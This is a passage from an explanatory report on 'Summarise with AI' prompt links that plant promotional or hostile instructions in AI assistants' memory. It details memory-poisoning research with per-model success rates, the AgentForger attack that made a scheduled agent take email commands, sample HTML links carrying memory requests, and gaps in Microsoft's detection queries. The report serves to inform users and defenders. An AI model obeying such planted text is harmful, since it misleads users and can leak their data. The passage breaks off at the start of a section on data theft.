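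OpenAI partly avoids the question in its rules for paying researchers. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of outside text that can reliably hijack a victim's agent, and OpenAI says the programme covers problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A separate programme handles those that do, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that staff may move reports between the two. OpenAI can therefore pay a researcher for a prompt injection without calling it a vulnerability.

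The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Some threshold is reasonable, because a model may obey a prompt once and ignore it the next time. But an attacker can send the same link to many people. If 10,000 people open a link that works 20% of the time, the attack succeeds against 2,000 of them even though it falls below the threshold.

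Microsoft puts some of the responsibility on users, advising them to check where a link leads before clicking and to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as executable downloads. Operating systems often warn people before they run a downloaded program, but in Varonis's tests, Rovo gave no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not label the session as started from an outside parameter.

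When a link auto-submits a prompt, the user has no chance to refuse it, so user error is a poor explanation. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user sends a pre-filled prompt without reading it. The user could have read it, but the product put a stranger's words in a box where people expect to find their own.

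## How one click can leave a lasting instruction

An assistant may keep something from a conversation after the user closes the tab that a prompt link opened. If the prompt asked the assistant to remember a company and it did, the same text can reach the model again weeks later, when the user has forgotten the link.

### How an assistant writes a memory

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next by itself, so the product around it has to store text and supply it again. ChatGPT's first memory feature did this simply, through a tool called `bio`. Willison (2024) found the tool's description by getting ChatGPT to print the instructions it receives at the start of a conversation. Whatever the model addressed to `bio` became a note, and the product added the user's notes to the model's input in later conversations.

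When a prompt link asks the assistant to remember something, the steps are:

1. The model receives the link's text, including the request to remember, as the user's message.
2. The model calls its memory function with a short text to save.
3. The product stores that text in the user's account.
4. In a later conversation, the product adds stored text to the model's input, alongside the user's new question.
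5. The model writes an answer based on both.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the process in two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store of memories before the click, U is the model's input in that session, and W is the part of the system that determines what to write. The new store, M′, holds M plus whatever W added. Later the user sends a new input, U′. R selects memories for it, and the model, G, produces the answer y. The link's prompt is part of U, which does not appear in the second equation. An outsider therefore needs to reach the assistant only once and plays no part in the later conversation.

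Products differ in how they save and retrieve memories. In ChatGPT and Claude, the model calls the memory function itself. With Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. To retrieve memories, some systems pick those closest in meaning to the question, some use a second model to select them, and some supply every stored memory each time. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as the example of the last approach.

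### Saved memory and past chats

An assistant can also use an old conversation even if it saved no memory from it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. A separate setting lets ChatGPT use past chats, so it may suggest Thai food when a user who once mentioned liking it asks about lunch.

Claude similarly separates saved memories from searches of past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as a list of topics while the user chats, either on its own or when told to remember something. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can see it.

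OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's saved memories in 2024 depended on strong cues, such as the word "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began releasing a memory system built on that process. The new system can pick up details that the user never asked it to keep.

A chat that began with a link enters the user's history like any other, so promotional text could influence the assistant's picture of the user even if the prompt never asks it to remember anything. But the memory process also revises old information, so a planted claim might fade. OpenAI judged the system on how well it recalls useful context, follows preferences and stays current, and none of those goals concerns text planted by an outsider.

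### From one reply to a scheduled agent

An instruction in a link may affect a single reply, for example by asking for a summary that praises the page. A rule in the opening message can also shape every reply until the user starts a new chat, because the product resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one.

An instruction saved to memory carries over into new chats and can remain until the user deletes it. It has no effect until the user asks a question.

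A scheduled agent is the longest-lasting form of planted instruction because it runs without the user. In July 2026 Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, described a flaw called AgentForger in the builder for ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. These agents can work in a user's email, files and chat services, and run on a schedule. The user normally describes the agent in a conversation with the builder, then reviews its settings, tests it and publishes it.

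In this attack, one query parameter in the link selected a template for the agent, and another, `initial_assistant_prompt`, held instructions that the builder submitted as soon as the page loaded. The victim had to be signed in, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one connector already set up.

In the demonstration, the builder created an agent, attached the victim's existing connectors and changed the Outlook setting so that the agent could act without asking. It then published the agent and gave it several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the researchers, so after the one click they could give it new work by email.

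Zenity Labs identified two causes. The builder accepted a prompt from another site without confirmation, and the same prompt could change the approval settings meant to restrain the agent. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

### A recommendation three weeks after the click

Suppose a fictional gardening site, Greenrow, publishes articles and sells tools. A reader finishes its article on pruning roses and presses "Summarise with AI". The link's prompt asks for a summary, and also asks the assistant to remember Greenrow as a good place to buy garden tools. Three weeks later the reader asks the assistant which secateurs to buy. For the click to affect the answer, and then her purchase, every step in this chain has to work:

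| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The reader is signed in, with memory switched on | She is logged out or has turned memory off |
| Sending | The product or the reader sends the prompt | The product only fills the box, and she deletes the second request |
| Saving | The model calls its memory function | The model writes the summary and ignores the rest, or a filter blocks the prompt |
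| Wording | The saved text still favours Greenrow | The system saves only that she grows roses |
| Keeping | The entry survives for three weeks | She finds and deletes it, or an update replaces it |
| Retrieval | The product supplies the entry with her question | The system selects other memories |
| Answering | The model gives the entry some weight | The model relies on independent reviews |
| Buying | She follows the advice | She compares several shops herself |

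If each of the seven steps up to the answer worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 21% of the time. It would fail for most readers, but could still work on hundreds of them if thousands pressed the button.

An answer shaped by the planted instruction might look ordinary. It could list four pairs of secateurs, with Greenrow's first and a sensible reason beside it, and the reader would have little reason to connect it to an article about roses. In Microsoft's hypothetical example of the same delay, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and later asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. The company signs a contract worth millions weeks after the click.

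### Do planted memories change later answers?

Researchers had planted memories in ChatGPT well before most of the experiments that measure how often planting them works. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 article by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed ChatGPT reading an outside document, saving each of the document's bullet points as a memory, and using those memories in a new conversation.

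Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (TRA-2025-11) describes an attack through the comment sections of news sites and blogs. An attacker posts an instruction as a comment, and a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the page. SearchGPT reads the page and cannot access the user's memories, but the researchers got it to include instructions for ChatGPT in its output. ChatGPT followed them and saved new memories, which could make it leak older ones.

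Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity, and OpenAI had not fixed it when the advisory came out. The attack does not need a prompt link because the instruction is in the comment, but a link could supply the request for the summary.

In October 2025 LayerX reported another one-click way to write to ChatGPT's memory. The malicious link led to a forged request that used the victim's login, rather than carrying a prompt.

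#### The stages measured separately

The most detailed measurements come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested six models in May 2026. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 aimed to change what the assistant says or believes, and 200 aimed to change what it does with tools. One language model wrote text meant to make the assistant save the false memory, and another criticised the failures until the text worked on many documents.

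The researchers then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of these concerned the subject of the false memory and half did not. Another model judged whether the memory had affected the assistant's behaviour. For memories about what the assistant says or believes, with later questions on a related subject, the results were:

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Used it once retrieved |
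|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

The saving rates are for systems in which the model calls the memory function itself. The two GPT models saved nearly everything but used it least, while Claude saved the least but used about two thirds of what it retrieved. A test that measured only saving would therefore rank the models misleadingly. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later question was related, and in at most 1% when it was not. For the Greenrow example, this suggests that the planted entry can affect the answer when the reader asks about garden tools but rarely does when she asks about train times.

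Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant, and instructions to leak data were among the harder ones. The surrounding product also mattered, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

Planting an instruction would probably be easier with a prompt link than with these documents. The team also tried system instructions that told the models not to form memories from outside content. Some of these greatly reduced the attack's success rate, but the models still saved memories when the user asked directly, as they should. A link's text reaches the model as a direct request from the user, so this kind of defence would probably not stop it.

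The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures show that real products were vulnerable but overstate how often a new attack would work.

#### A memory that already has contents

Several studies disagree about what happens when planted text competes with ordinary memories. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which an attacker plants records in an agent's memory using only ordinary-looking queries, and the records later mislead other users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports success rates of over 95% for planting a record and over 70% for the whole attack, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1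 8B.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found much lower success rates when the memory already held correct records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when the system retrieved three records for each question, 20% with five and 38% with ten. The highest rate on Llama was about 27%. The memory began with only six correct records, and according to the study, a hospital system with millions would be far harder to poison.

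Later work supports this, with exceptions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled five memory systems with harmless conversation histories before the test. Planted text still reached later tasks in four of them, but less often than without those histories. In Letta, which had been the most affected of the five, it no longer reached any. *MemPoison* (2026), by contrast, found that planted entries stayed effective after 10 to 40 further rounds of harmless dialogue. Unlike a plain request to remember a shop, its entries were deliberately worded in a way that made them look important and kept later updates from overwriting them.

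*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that its planted text was saved in 98% of attempts on average. Mem0 and another system, ExpeL, were the exceptions because they rewrite text before storing it and sometimes lost the instruction. This is the "wording" failure in the Greenrow table. The agents acted on the planted text 60% of the time on average.

*InjecMEM* (2026) steered later answers after a single interaction, which a prompt link also provides. However, the command it planted had been specially trained to keep working in different contexts.

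Differences in retrieval explain much of the disagreement. A system that picks a few memories out of thousands can easily miss a planted sentence, whereas an assistant that supplies every saved memory each time will always pass it to the model, which may or may not use it. None of these experiments followed an ordinary user from a prompt link to a purchase, so the effect of a real "Summarise with AI" button on later recommendations is still unmeasured. The laboratory results make some effect plausible when the assistant saves the text and the user later asks a question closely related to it.

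### What users see and what they can delete

In Rehberger's 2024 tests, ChatGPT showed "Memory updated" at the top of a reply after saving something. Embrace The Red advised users to inspect the change whenever this message appeared. The notice helps only if the user is looking at the page and knows what it means. When a background process builds memory from past chats, there may be no single moment to show a notice.

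Users can check what the assistant has stored:

- **ChatGPT:** Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. Depending on the account, this shows a summary, a list of saved memories or both.
- **Claude:** Settings, then Memory. Everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics, and the user can edit or delete each one.
- **Microsoft 365 Copilot:** Settings, Chat, Copilot chat, Manage settings, Personalization, then Saved memories.

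A list is easier to check than a summary. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT may also show "Sources" below an answer, such as a saved memory or an old chat, but these may not include everything that shaped the answer. Willison objected to ChatGPT's use of chat history because it took away the control he had when he could read the saved notes and delete the unhelpful ones.

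In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting the chat that a link opened does not delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and to remove the information from anywhere else it appears, such as archived chats, files and connected apps. If the chat remains, ChatGPT may draw on it again. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject without deleting the source. After a saved memory is deleted, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

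In Claude, pausing memory keeps the stored entries but stops the assistant from using them, while resetting deletes them all, including the good ones. A ChatGPT user can test a doubtful prompt by pasting it into a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories. If the user later saves that chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can affect memory.

Companies have a harder job, because the entry may be in any employee's account. Varonis found that a memory write in consumer Copilot left no log entry that security software would flag. Anthropic does not log individual members' memory edits for the organisations that use Claude, and owners cannot read those memories. In June, Microsoft (2026) described audit events that show an organisation's security staff when memory changes, along with protection against manipulated calls to the memory function. It based its case study on reports by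 Rehberger and two other researchers. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's own account on Embrace The Red, covers memory flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched.

Changing the password does not help, as Varonis noted of CoSnitch's memory write, because a password only controls who can sign in, and the person who wrote the prompt link never did. The planted text is stored with the account on the provider's servers, and the product supplies it to the model whenever the user returns. Switching to a new phone or browser does not help either, because the user signs in to the same account and gets the same memories.

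## "Summarise with AI" buttons that ask to be remembered

Greenrow, the fictional gardening site, could build its summary button with one line of HTML, the language of web pages:

```html
<a href="https://chatgpt.com/?q=Summarise%20greenrow.example%2Fpruning-roses">Summarise with AI</a>
```

The text in quotation marks after `href` is the address that opens when a reader clicks. The words between the two tags are the button's label. Nothing in HTML ties the label to the prompt, so Greenrow can lengthen the prompt and leave the label alone:

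```html
<a href="https://chatgpt.com/?q=Summarise%20greenrow.example%2Fpruning-roses%20[request to remember Greenrow]">Summarise with AI</a>
```

The words in square brackets stand for a second request, which asks the assistant to remember Greenrow as a trusted source on gardening. The two buttons look identical, and both can produce a summary of the article. A reader can tell them apart by hovering over them, or by reading the chat box if the product waits before sending the prompt.

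Site owners rarely need to write these links by hand. *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (Berry, 2025) describes a free code package that builds them. The site owner writes a template with slots for the page's address and the brand's name, and the package returns a link for each assistant. Berry's sample template asks the assistant for a summary and then to remember the brand as an expert in its field. Once the owner has set this up, every article on the site can include the memory request.

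The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots from Microsoft's productivityhub example. The whole prompt was visible in the chat box, but the assistant had already started to answer. The prompt called the site the best source for productivity advice. The resulting memory entry, dated 29 January 2026, recorded the site as the user's preferred source, although the user had expressed no such preference.

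### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft published its study of these buttons in February 2026 and named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning, which means poisoning an assistant's memory to make it favour a company or source. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that were meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes.

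Microsoft words some of the figures differently in the summary at the top of its post and in the body:

| | Summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "over 50" | 50 |
| Companies | 31 | 31 |
| Industries | 14 | "more than a dozen" |

The differences between Microsoft's two versions are small, but they led to errors in other reports. The Decoder reported more than 50 prompts. CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) reported 50 prompts but put the companies in "dozens" of industry sectors, more than either of Microsoft's versions supports.

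All the companies were real businesses, in industries including finance, health, legal services, online software, marketing, food and recipes, and business services. One sold security products. Microsoft found the prompts behind summary buttons and friendly-looking share links, and some of the links arrived in emails. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

Most of the published examples combine a request to summarise a page with an instruction to remember the company as "a trusted source", an "authoritative source" or "the go-to source" for a subject. Many extend the instruction to future conversations or citations. For example, an education service asked to be remembered for citations, and a financial blog for questions about cryptocurrency.

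The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy. One example, which Microsoft altered to hide the company's identity, instructed the assistant to remember a sales platform and a list of its features, such as finding decision-makers, automating outreach and booking meetings. This goes further than asking for trust, because it gives the assistant sentences it could repeat when the user asks about sales software.

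Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website might trust what strangers post in its comment sections and forums, including hostile instructions. This is plausible, but Microsoft did not report testing it.

#### What the count leaves open

Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links. The recipient of an emailed link may have deleted the message unread. The study also counts distinct prompts, so a prompt sent to a million people would count the same as one sent to ten.

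It is also unknown how many memories the links created. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, but gives no success rates. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that people had reported earlier. Given the laboratory experiments on planted memories, it is likely that some of the prompts worked on some products.

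The study also does not show how common the practice is on the web. Microsoft does not say how many links to assistants it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate what share of them asked the assistant to remember something. Email is also an odd place to look for website buttons, since a button appears in email traffic only if someone puts its link in a message. Many more than 31 companies could be doing this, and they could still be a small fraction of the sites that offer AI buttons.

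Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend, and CSO Online wrote that it appeared to be "spreading like wildfire". A single 60-day count cannot measure growth. The number of tools that have appeared since mid-2025 is better evidence of it.

Microsoft's observation that every prompt contained wording such as "remember" may reflect how the prompts were selected. The researchers counted only attempts to influence memory, which excluded honest summary links. Microsoft does not explain how it found the 50 prompts. If the researchers searched for words like "remember", they would have found only prompts that used them.

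Microsoft's post describes hypothetical harms, which it labels as illustrations. In one, a small business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, and an assistant with a planted preference for a crypto platform plays down the risk. In another, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant leaves out the game's unmoderated chat. In both, a short request to trust a source makes the assistant give bad advice on a serious matter, which is a much larger effect than moving a shop to the top of a list. The study contains no evidence of this larger effect.

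#### Evidence since February 2026

Later publications add cases but no new count. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, an August 2026 article by Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, repeats Microsoft's figures and describes two more businesses. One sells software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. Its blog had summary buttons for four assistants, and the prompt also asked the assistant to tag the site as a source of expertise. The other sells web security and put "ask AI" buttons on pages that compared it with competitors.

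The nearest later measurement is a Google scan for instructions in web pages' own text, so it provides little evidence about the prompts behind buttons. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched stored copies of public web pages for known prompt injection patterns, and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. One purpose of the injections it found was search engine optimisation (making a site rank higher in search results).

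Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by the search consultant Casey Markee, gives click figures for one site, the food blog Leite's Culinaria, which added AI buttons in June 2025. On recipe pages, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times for dietary changes and 745 times (about 8% of these clicks) for a summary. Readers therefore do use AI buttons, at least on a popular cooking site, but the figures don't measure how often a button leads to a saved memory. Markee also does not give the wording of the prompts behind the buttons.

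### Where the buttons came from

Microsoft traced the prompts to public tools. An earlier version of its post named CiteMET, the package that Berry describes, and AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. The later version lists only CiteMET and does not explain the change.

Both go back to Metehan Yesilyurt, a marketer who was losing visitors from Google. On 29 June 2025, he proposed in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) that websites add buttons for sharing an article with an AI assistant, like their existing buttons for sharing it on social media. He called the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and described it as "SEO for AI memory", where SEO stands for search engine optimisation.

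The sample prompts in his post for shops, recipe sites and travel guides contain only tasks involving the page, such as comparing a product with its alternatives or adapting a recipe to a diet. The samples for his own site also include instructions to remember the site, cite it later or associate it with expertise in AI and search. A reader could have copied a useful button without the memory request.

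Yesilyurt also suggested that a shop could spread the links before Black Friday through newsletters, product pages, social media and QR codes on television, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began. He compared this to building an email list, though people who join an email list usually know that they have joined.

The idea spread quickly among people who sell visibility in AI answers. On 23 July 2025, less than four weeks after Yesilyurt's post, Andrew (2025) announced a button generator called sharebuttons.ai on the Indie Hackers forum. According to a reply in the thread, the idea came from a research document which suggested that AI share links could make brands more visible, while traditional share buttons were becoming less effective. The marketing agency NUOPTIMA promoted CiteMET as a way to "nudge" users to give a site's content to AI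 models, with prompts that could mark the site as a trusted source.

LLMrefs, a company that tracks how brands rank in AI answers, maintains the free CiteMET package. AInauten's *AI SUMMARY WIDGET* offers a ready-made prompt named "Cite & Remember", which asks the assistant to treat the page as an authoritative reference. AInauten claims, citing only "early data", that AI share buttons get 45% more clicks than social ones. Yesilyurt published a WordPress plugin, and Search Engine Land lists others from Feast, Hubbub and Shareaholic.

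A plugin of this kind does not have to ask the assistant to remember anything. The WordPress plugin *Pointwise Summary* offers buttons for six assistants, and its description mentions short summaries, lists of key points and detailed overviews. Readers get the same convenience, and the site still gets the assistant to read its article.

A website owner who uses a plugin may not have written the memory request. A blogger, for example, could install a summary-button plugin and keep the default prompt without reading it. This makes it hard to know how many of the 31 companies set out to alter people's assistants and how many copied a template, and Microsoft's study does not separate the two.

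### The marketers' case

Markee gives the fullest defence of the buttons. He works with food bloggers, who depend heavily on search traffic, and argues that their readers were already copying recipes into chatbots to convert measurements or replace an ingredient. A button makes this easier and keeps the blog's name attached to the answer. The click figures from Leite's Culinaria fit this account, since readers mostly used the buttons to change recipes.

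Markee also argues that a memory request has very little effect because it changes only one person's assistant, and that person can inspect and delete the entry. It does not retrain the model, raise the site in Google's results or affect what other people's assistants recommend. He considers it more like a bookmark than like the old tricks for manipulating search engines, which changed the results for everyone.

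Berry makes larger claims for the same buttons. He says repeated shares could influence how assistants recognise a brand in general, and that companies may later train new models on the conversations, so that the models retain information about the brand. Markee rejects this and lists training data among the things that AI buttons do not affect. Berry offers no measurements. If he were right, Markee's defence would be weaker, because one reader's click could influence the answers given to others.

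The evidence that the buttons bring in visitors is weak. Yesilyurt published screenshots of his traffic and wrote that a trial on his 20 most visited pages went well, but he did not describe a comparison with similar pages without the buttons. Leite's Culinaria had 1,835 visits from ChatGPT between November 2025 and March 2026, up from 232 in the same months a year earlier. More people were using ChatGPT by then, so some of this growth would have happened without the buttons.

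Markee also compares two of the blog's recipe pages. Clicks from search rose 36% on the page with both a written summary and AI buttons, and fell 17% on the page with only the buttons. He concludes that the written summaries probably help with search and the buttons do not. Two pages are too few to prove this, but a site owner has no reason, based on his figures, to expect much from a memory request.

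The most important part of the defence is that users can see the prompt. Markee condemns text hidden in a web page that tells an assistant to ignore its instructions and always recommend the site. He approves of a pre-filled prompt that asks the assistant to summarise a recipe and remember the site for gluten-free baking, because the user can read the prompt, edit it or close the page. Microsoft's definition of AI Recommendation Poisoning makes no exception for visible prompts, so it would probably cover the gluten-free prompt if the button said only "Summarise".

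#### What changed after Microsoft's study

According to De Wet (2026) in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, CiteMET's creator responded that "remember" was never intended to be coercive. This is believable, given that he published the method openly under his own name. But a reader who presses the button does not see the marketing blog where he explained it, so even if he meant well, they may not know what the prompt contains.

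The tools changed little. In April 2026, *AI Share Button URL Creator* still promised to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". In June, the public description of LLMrefs' *citemet* package still included a prompt asking the assistant to remember the brand as an authoritative source. Yesilyurt's post still contained its memory requests in November.

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, quoted that post's claim to site owners that the buttons "train models to associate your domain with topics". That sentence is no longer in the post, though the lines before and after it remain. Yesilyurt may have removed it before Microsoft's study, since the post's metadata dates its last recorded change to 2 November 2025.

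Advice to site owners moved towards openness. Markee, writing after the study, tells them to show users exactly what a button does and what prompt it will send. However, his example of good practice, from the recipe site Platter Talk, still includes a request for the assistant to associate the site with expertise in air fryer cod, which he describes as a possible bookmark for the reader.

### When a share button becomes deceptive

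Search Engine Journal objected that nothing in the link warns users that it will try to enter their ChatGPT memory. This is not literally true, because the full address contains the request, but few people read an encoded address before pressing a button. Most rely on the label, and a reader who presses "Summarise with AI" has agreed only to a summary.

Markee would reply that the prompt appears in the chat box. That reply holds when the link pre-fills the prompt, but not when it submits the prompt automatically. Microsoft and Reflectiz both describe the buttons' prompts as running automatically, while Markee describes users editing them first. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on the product and the time. Site owners do not control whether the prompt is pre-filled or submitted, so those who want consent have to ask for it on the page, before the user clicks.

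Markee mentions buttons labelled "Remember this site", and someone who presses one has asked for a memory. Greenrow could offer such a button beside a plain summary button, so that readers could get the summary without the memory. Fewer people would probably press the memory button. A company that puts both requests behind a "Summarise with AI" button gets its memory request into the accounts of readers who would have refused it.

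Even an honest label can understate the request. If a button is labelled "Save this site" but its prompt contains an instruction to treat the site as an authority, the reader has agreed only to save it. A bookmark records where a page is, while "trusted source" and "expert" are judgements about quality that a reader who has just finished one article may not hold. The bookmark comparison would fit a neutral entry, such as a note that the user read Greenrow's article on pruning roses and may want to find it again.

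Reflectiz considers a leading question in a prompt aggressive marketing, but calls the link poisoning when it alters the assistant's memory without the user's knowledge or consent. Its example of marketing is a payment company's button with a prompt asking how the company makes instant cross-border transfers possible. The question assumes that the company does this well, but a reader can see the assumption, and it affects only one conversation.

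The web security company's widget in Reflectiz's article shows a weakness in this rule. It invited visitors to ask AI instead of taking the company's word for it. The prompt then told the assistant to base its answer solely on the company's page and to save the company's domain as a trusted source. Even without the request about memory, a visitor who wanted an independent opinion would get the company's claims as the assistant's answer. A button can therefore deceive people without changing the assistant's memory, although the harm is easier to correct when the next conversation starts afresh.

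Some marketers see these buttons as a new form of an old practice. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) likens them to search engine optimisation and expects a big business. In *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, Walsh (2026) compares prompt injection with the white text on a white background that site owners once used to fool search engines. Microsoft also draws a comparison with adware, software that shows unwanted advertisements on a person's device. Adware is the closer match for a planted memory, because both stay with one user and keep working after the user has left the site that delivered them.

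### Law and platform rules

The legal position is unsettled. CSO Online described the technique as "currently legal", but it did not name a country or a law, and a technology news site is a weak authority on law. Many countries' advertising laws ban misleading practices in general, so a regulator might not need a rule about AI to act against a deceptive button.

An investigator can easily copy the prompt and the button's label from the page's code. It would be harder to show that the memory request changed what people bought, because the evidence is spread across private accounts and an assistant may ignore the request. The investigator would also have to decide whether to pursue the company that displayed the button, the maker of the plugin that supplied the prompt, or both.

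AI platforms could act against the buttons without court action, but Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, a news report on the study, noted that it was unclear whether they would treat the buttons as a policy violation with consequences or leave them as a grey-area marketing tactic. Microsoft treated the buttons as an attack in technical terms but did not name the 31 companies, so the study itself did not harm their reputations.

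An AI company has limited power over a website that links to its product. It can make its assistant ignore the memory request in the link, but the website's owner may have no account for it to suspend. A search engine has more power, because websites depend on its rankings. Markee is right that Google has no clear way to penalise a site for what a user does in a private chat, but the link is usually in the page's code, which Google's software already reads when it indexes the site. Google could therefore lower the ranking of pages with memory requests without seeing any conversations.

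### Searching for the links

Because the prompt is in the link's address, an organisation can search its own records for memory requests. Microsoft published three search queries for security teams that use its Defender products. The first searches links in email, and the second searches those in Teams, its workplace chat service. The third looks for links that people clicked, and works only for organisations that use Safe Links, Microsoft's link-checking service.

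Each query does the following:

1. It keeps links whose domain contains "copilot", "chatgpt", "gemini", "claude", "perplexity", "grok" or "openai".
2. It takes the value of the `prompt` parameter or, if there is none, the value of `q`.
3. It decodes that value into ordinary text.
4. It reports the link if the text contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

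The sample queries cover a week, and a team can extend them to 30 days. The email and Teams queries show only that a link reached someone. The third query shows who clicked, so the team knows whom to ask about their saved memories, but it does not show whether the assistant saved anything.

#### A false alarm

Suppose a garden designer emails a colleague a link that asks ChatGPT about an article on climate and roses:

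`chatgpt.com/?q=Summarise%20the%20future%20of%20rose%20growing`

The domain contains "chatgpt", so the link passes the first step. It has no `prompt` parameter, so the query reads `q` and decodes it as "Summarise the future of rose growing". The word "future" is on the list, so the query reports the link, even though the prompt contains no instruction to remember anything and promotes no one. The query would also report a shared link with a prompt about how to cite a book.

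Removing "future" from the list would be a mistake, however, because the query would then miss the consent-software company's prompt. The company asked the assistant to tag its site as a source of expertise "for future reference", and the prompt contained none of the other six words. Reflectiz's advice repeats only two of Microsoft's search terms, "remember" and "trusted source", and neither would find this prompt.

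*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of privacy in ChatGPT logs, ran into a similar problem. To check whether users had asked for the memories that ChatGPT saved, the researchers searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", allowing for misspellings. When they accepted matches below 80% similarity, the search flagged casual questions such as "do you remember the news?" When they required a closer match, it missed obvious typing errors. Microsoft's queries don't allow for misspellings, but they would still flag the question about the news.

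#### A miss

Yesilyurt's post includes a sample link for Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. Its prompt asks for a summary and describes his site as a trusted resource, so it contains the keyword "trusted". The address begins like this:

`x.com/i/grok?text=`

The query discards the link at the first step because it checks only the domain, `x.com`, and the word "grok" is in the path. To find the link, a security team would have to add `x.com` to the list and also make the query read the `text` parameter, which contains the prompt. The query currently reads only `prompt` and `q`.

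Other links from the promoters' own pages fail at different points:

| Link | Domain on the list | Parameter read | Keyword in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose-growing question to ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, `q` | "future" | False alarm |
| Yesilyurt's Grok link | No, `x.com` | No, `text` | "trusted" | Missed |
| Yesilyurt's link to Google's AI Mode | No, `google.com` | Yes, `q` | "remember", "authoritative" | Missed |
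| Berry's Gemini format with his template | Yes | No, `prompt_text` | "remember" | Missed |

Google's AI Mode is the chatbot version of its search page. Adding `google.com` to the list would catch the AI Mode link, but the query would also test every shared link to an ordinary Google search, and many of those contain words like "future" or "memory". The query also misses Berry's Gemini link, but that link may not fill the chat box at all, because Gemini has no documented way to accept a prompt from a URL.

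Searching emails for these prompts also misses those behind shortened links. Yesilyurt recommends services such as Bitly for counting clicks. The email then contains only a short address on Bitly's domain, and the prompt is in the longer address to which Bitly forwards the browser. An organisation that records the addresses its staff's browsers visit could still find the prompt in those records.

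An employee who presses a summary button on a public blog did not receive the link by email or Teams, so the first two queries will not find it. Microsoft suggests running similar searches on browser histories and on web proxy logs, which record the addresses an organisation's computers request. These records cover the places where the buttons are most likely to be, but they also contain questions that employees typed into the address bar. A security team searching them for the word "memory" may read someone's private question about a parent with dementia.

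## From one click to stolen data

A planted recommendation can influence a user without any data leaving the account. To steal data, the person who wrote the prompt link also has to get that data to a computer they control. Besides CoSnitch, researchers at security companies have demonstrated one-click thefts of this kind in the consumer and business versions of Microsoft's Copilot, in Atlassian's Rovo and in Perplexity's Comet browser.

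### What a theft needs

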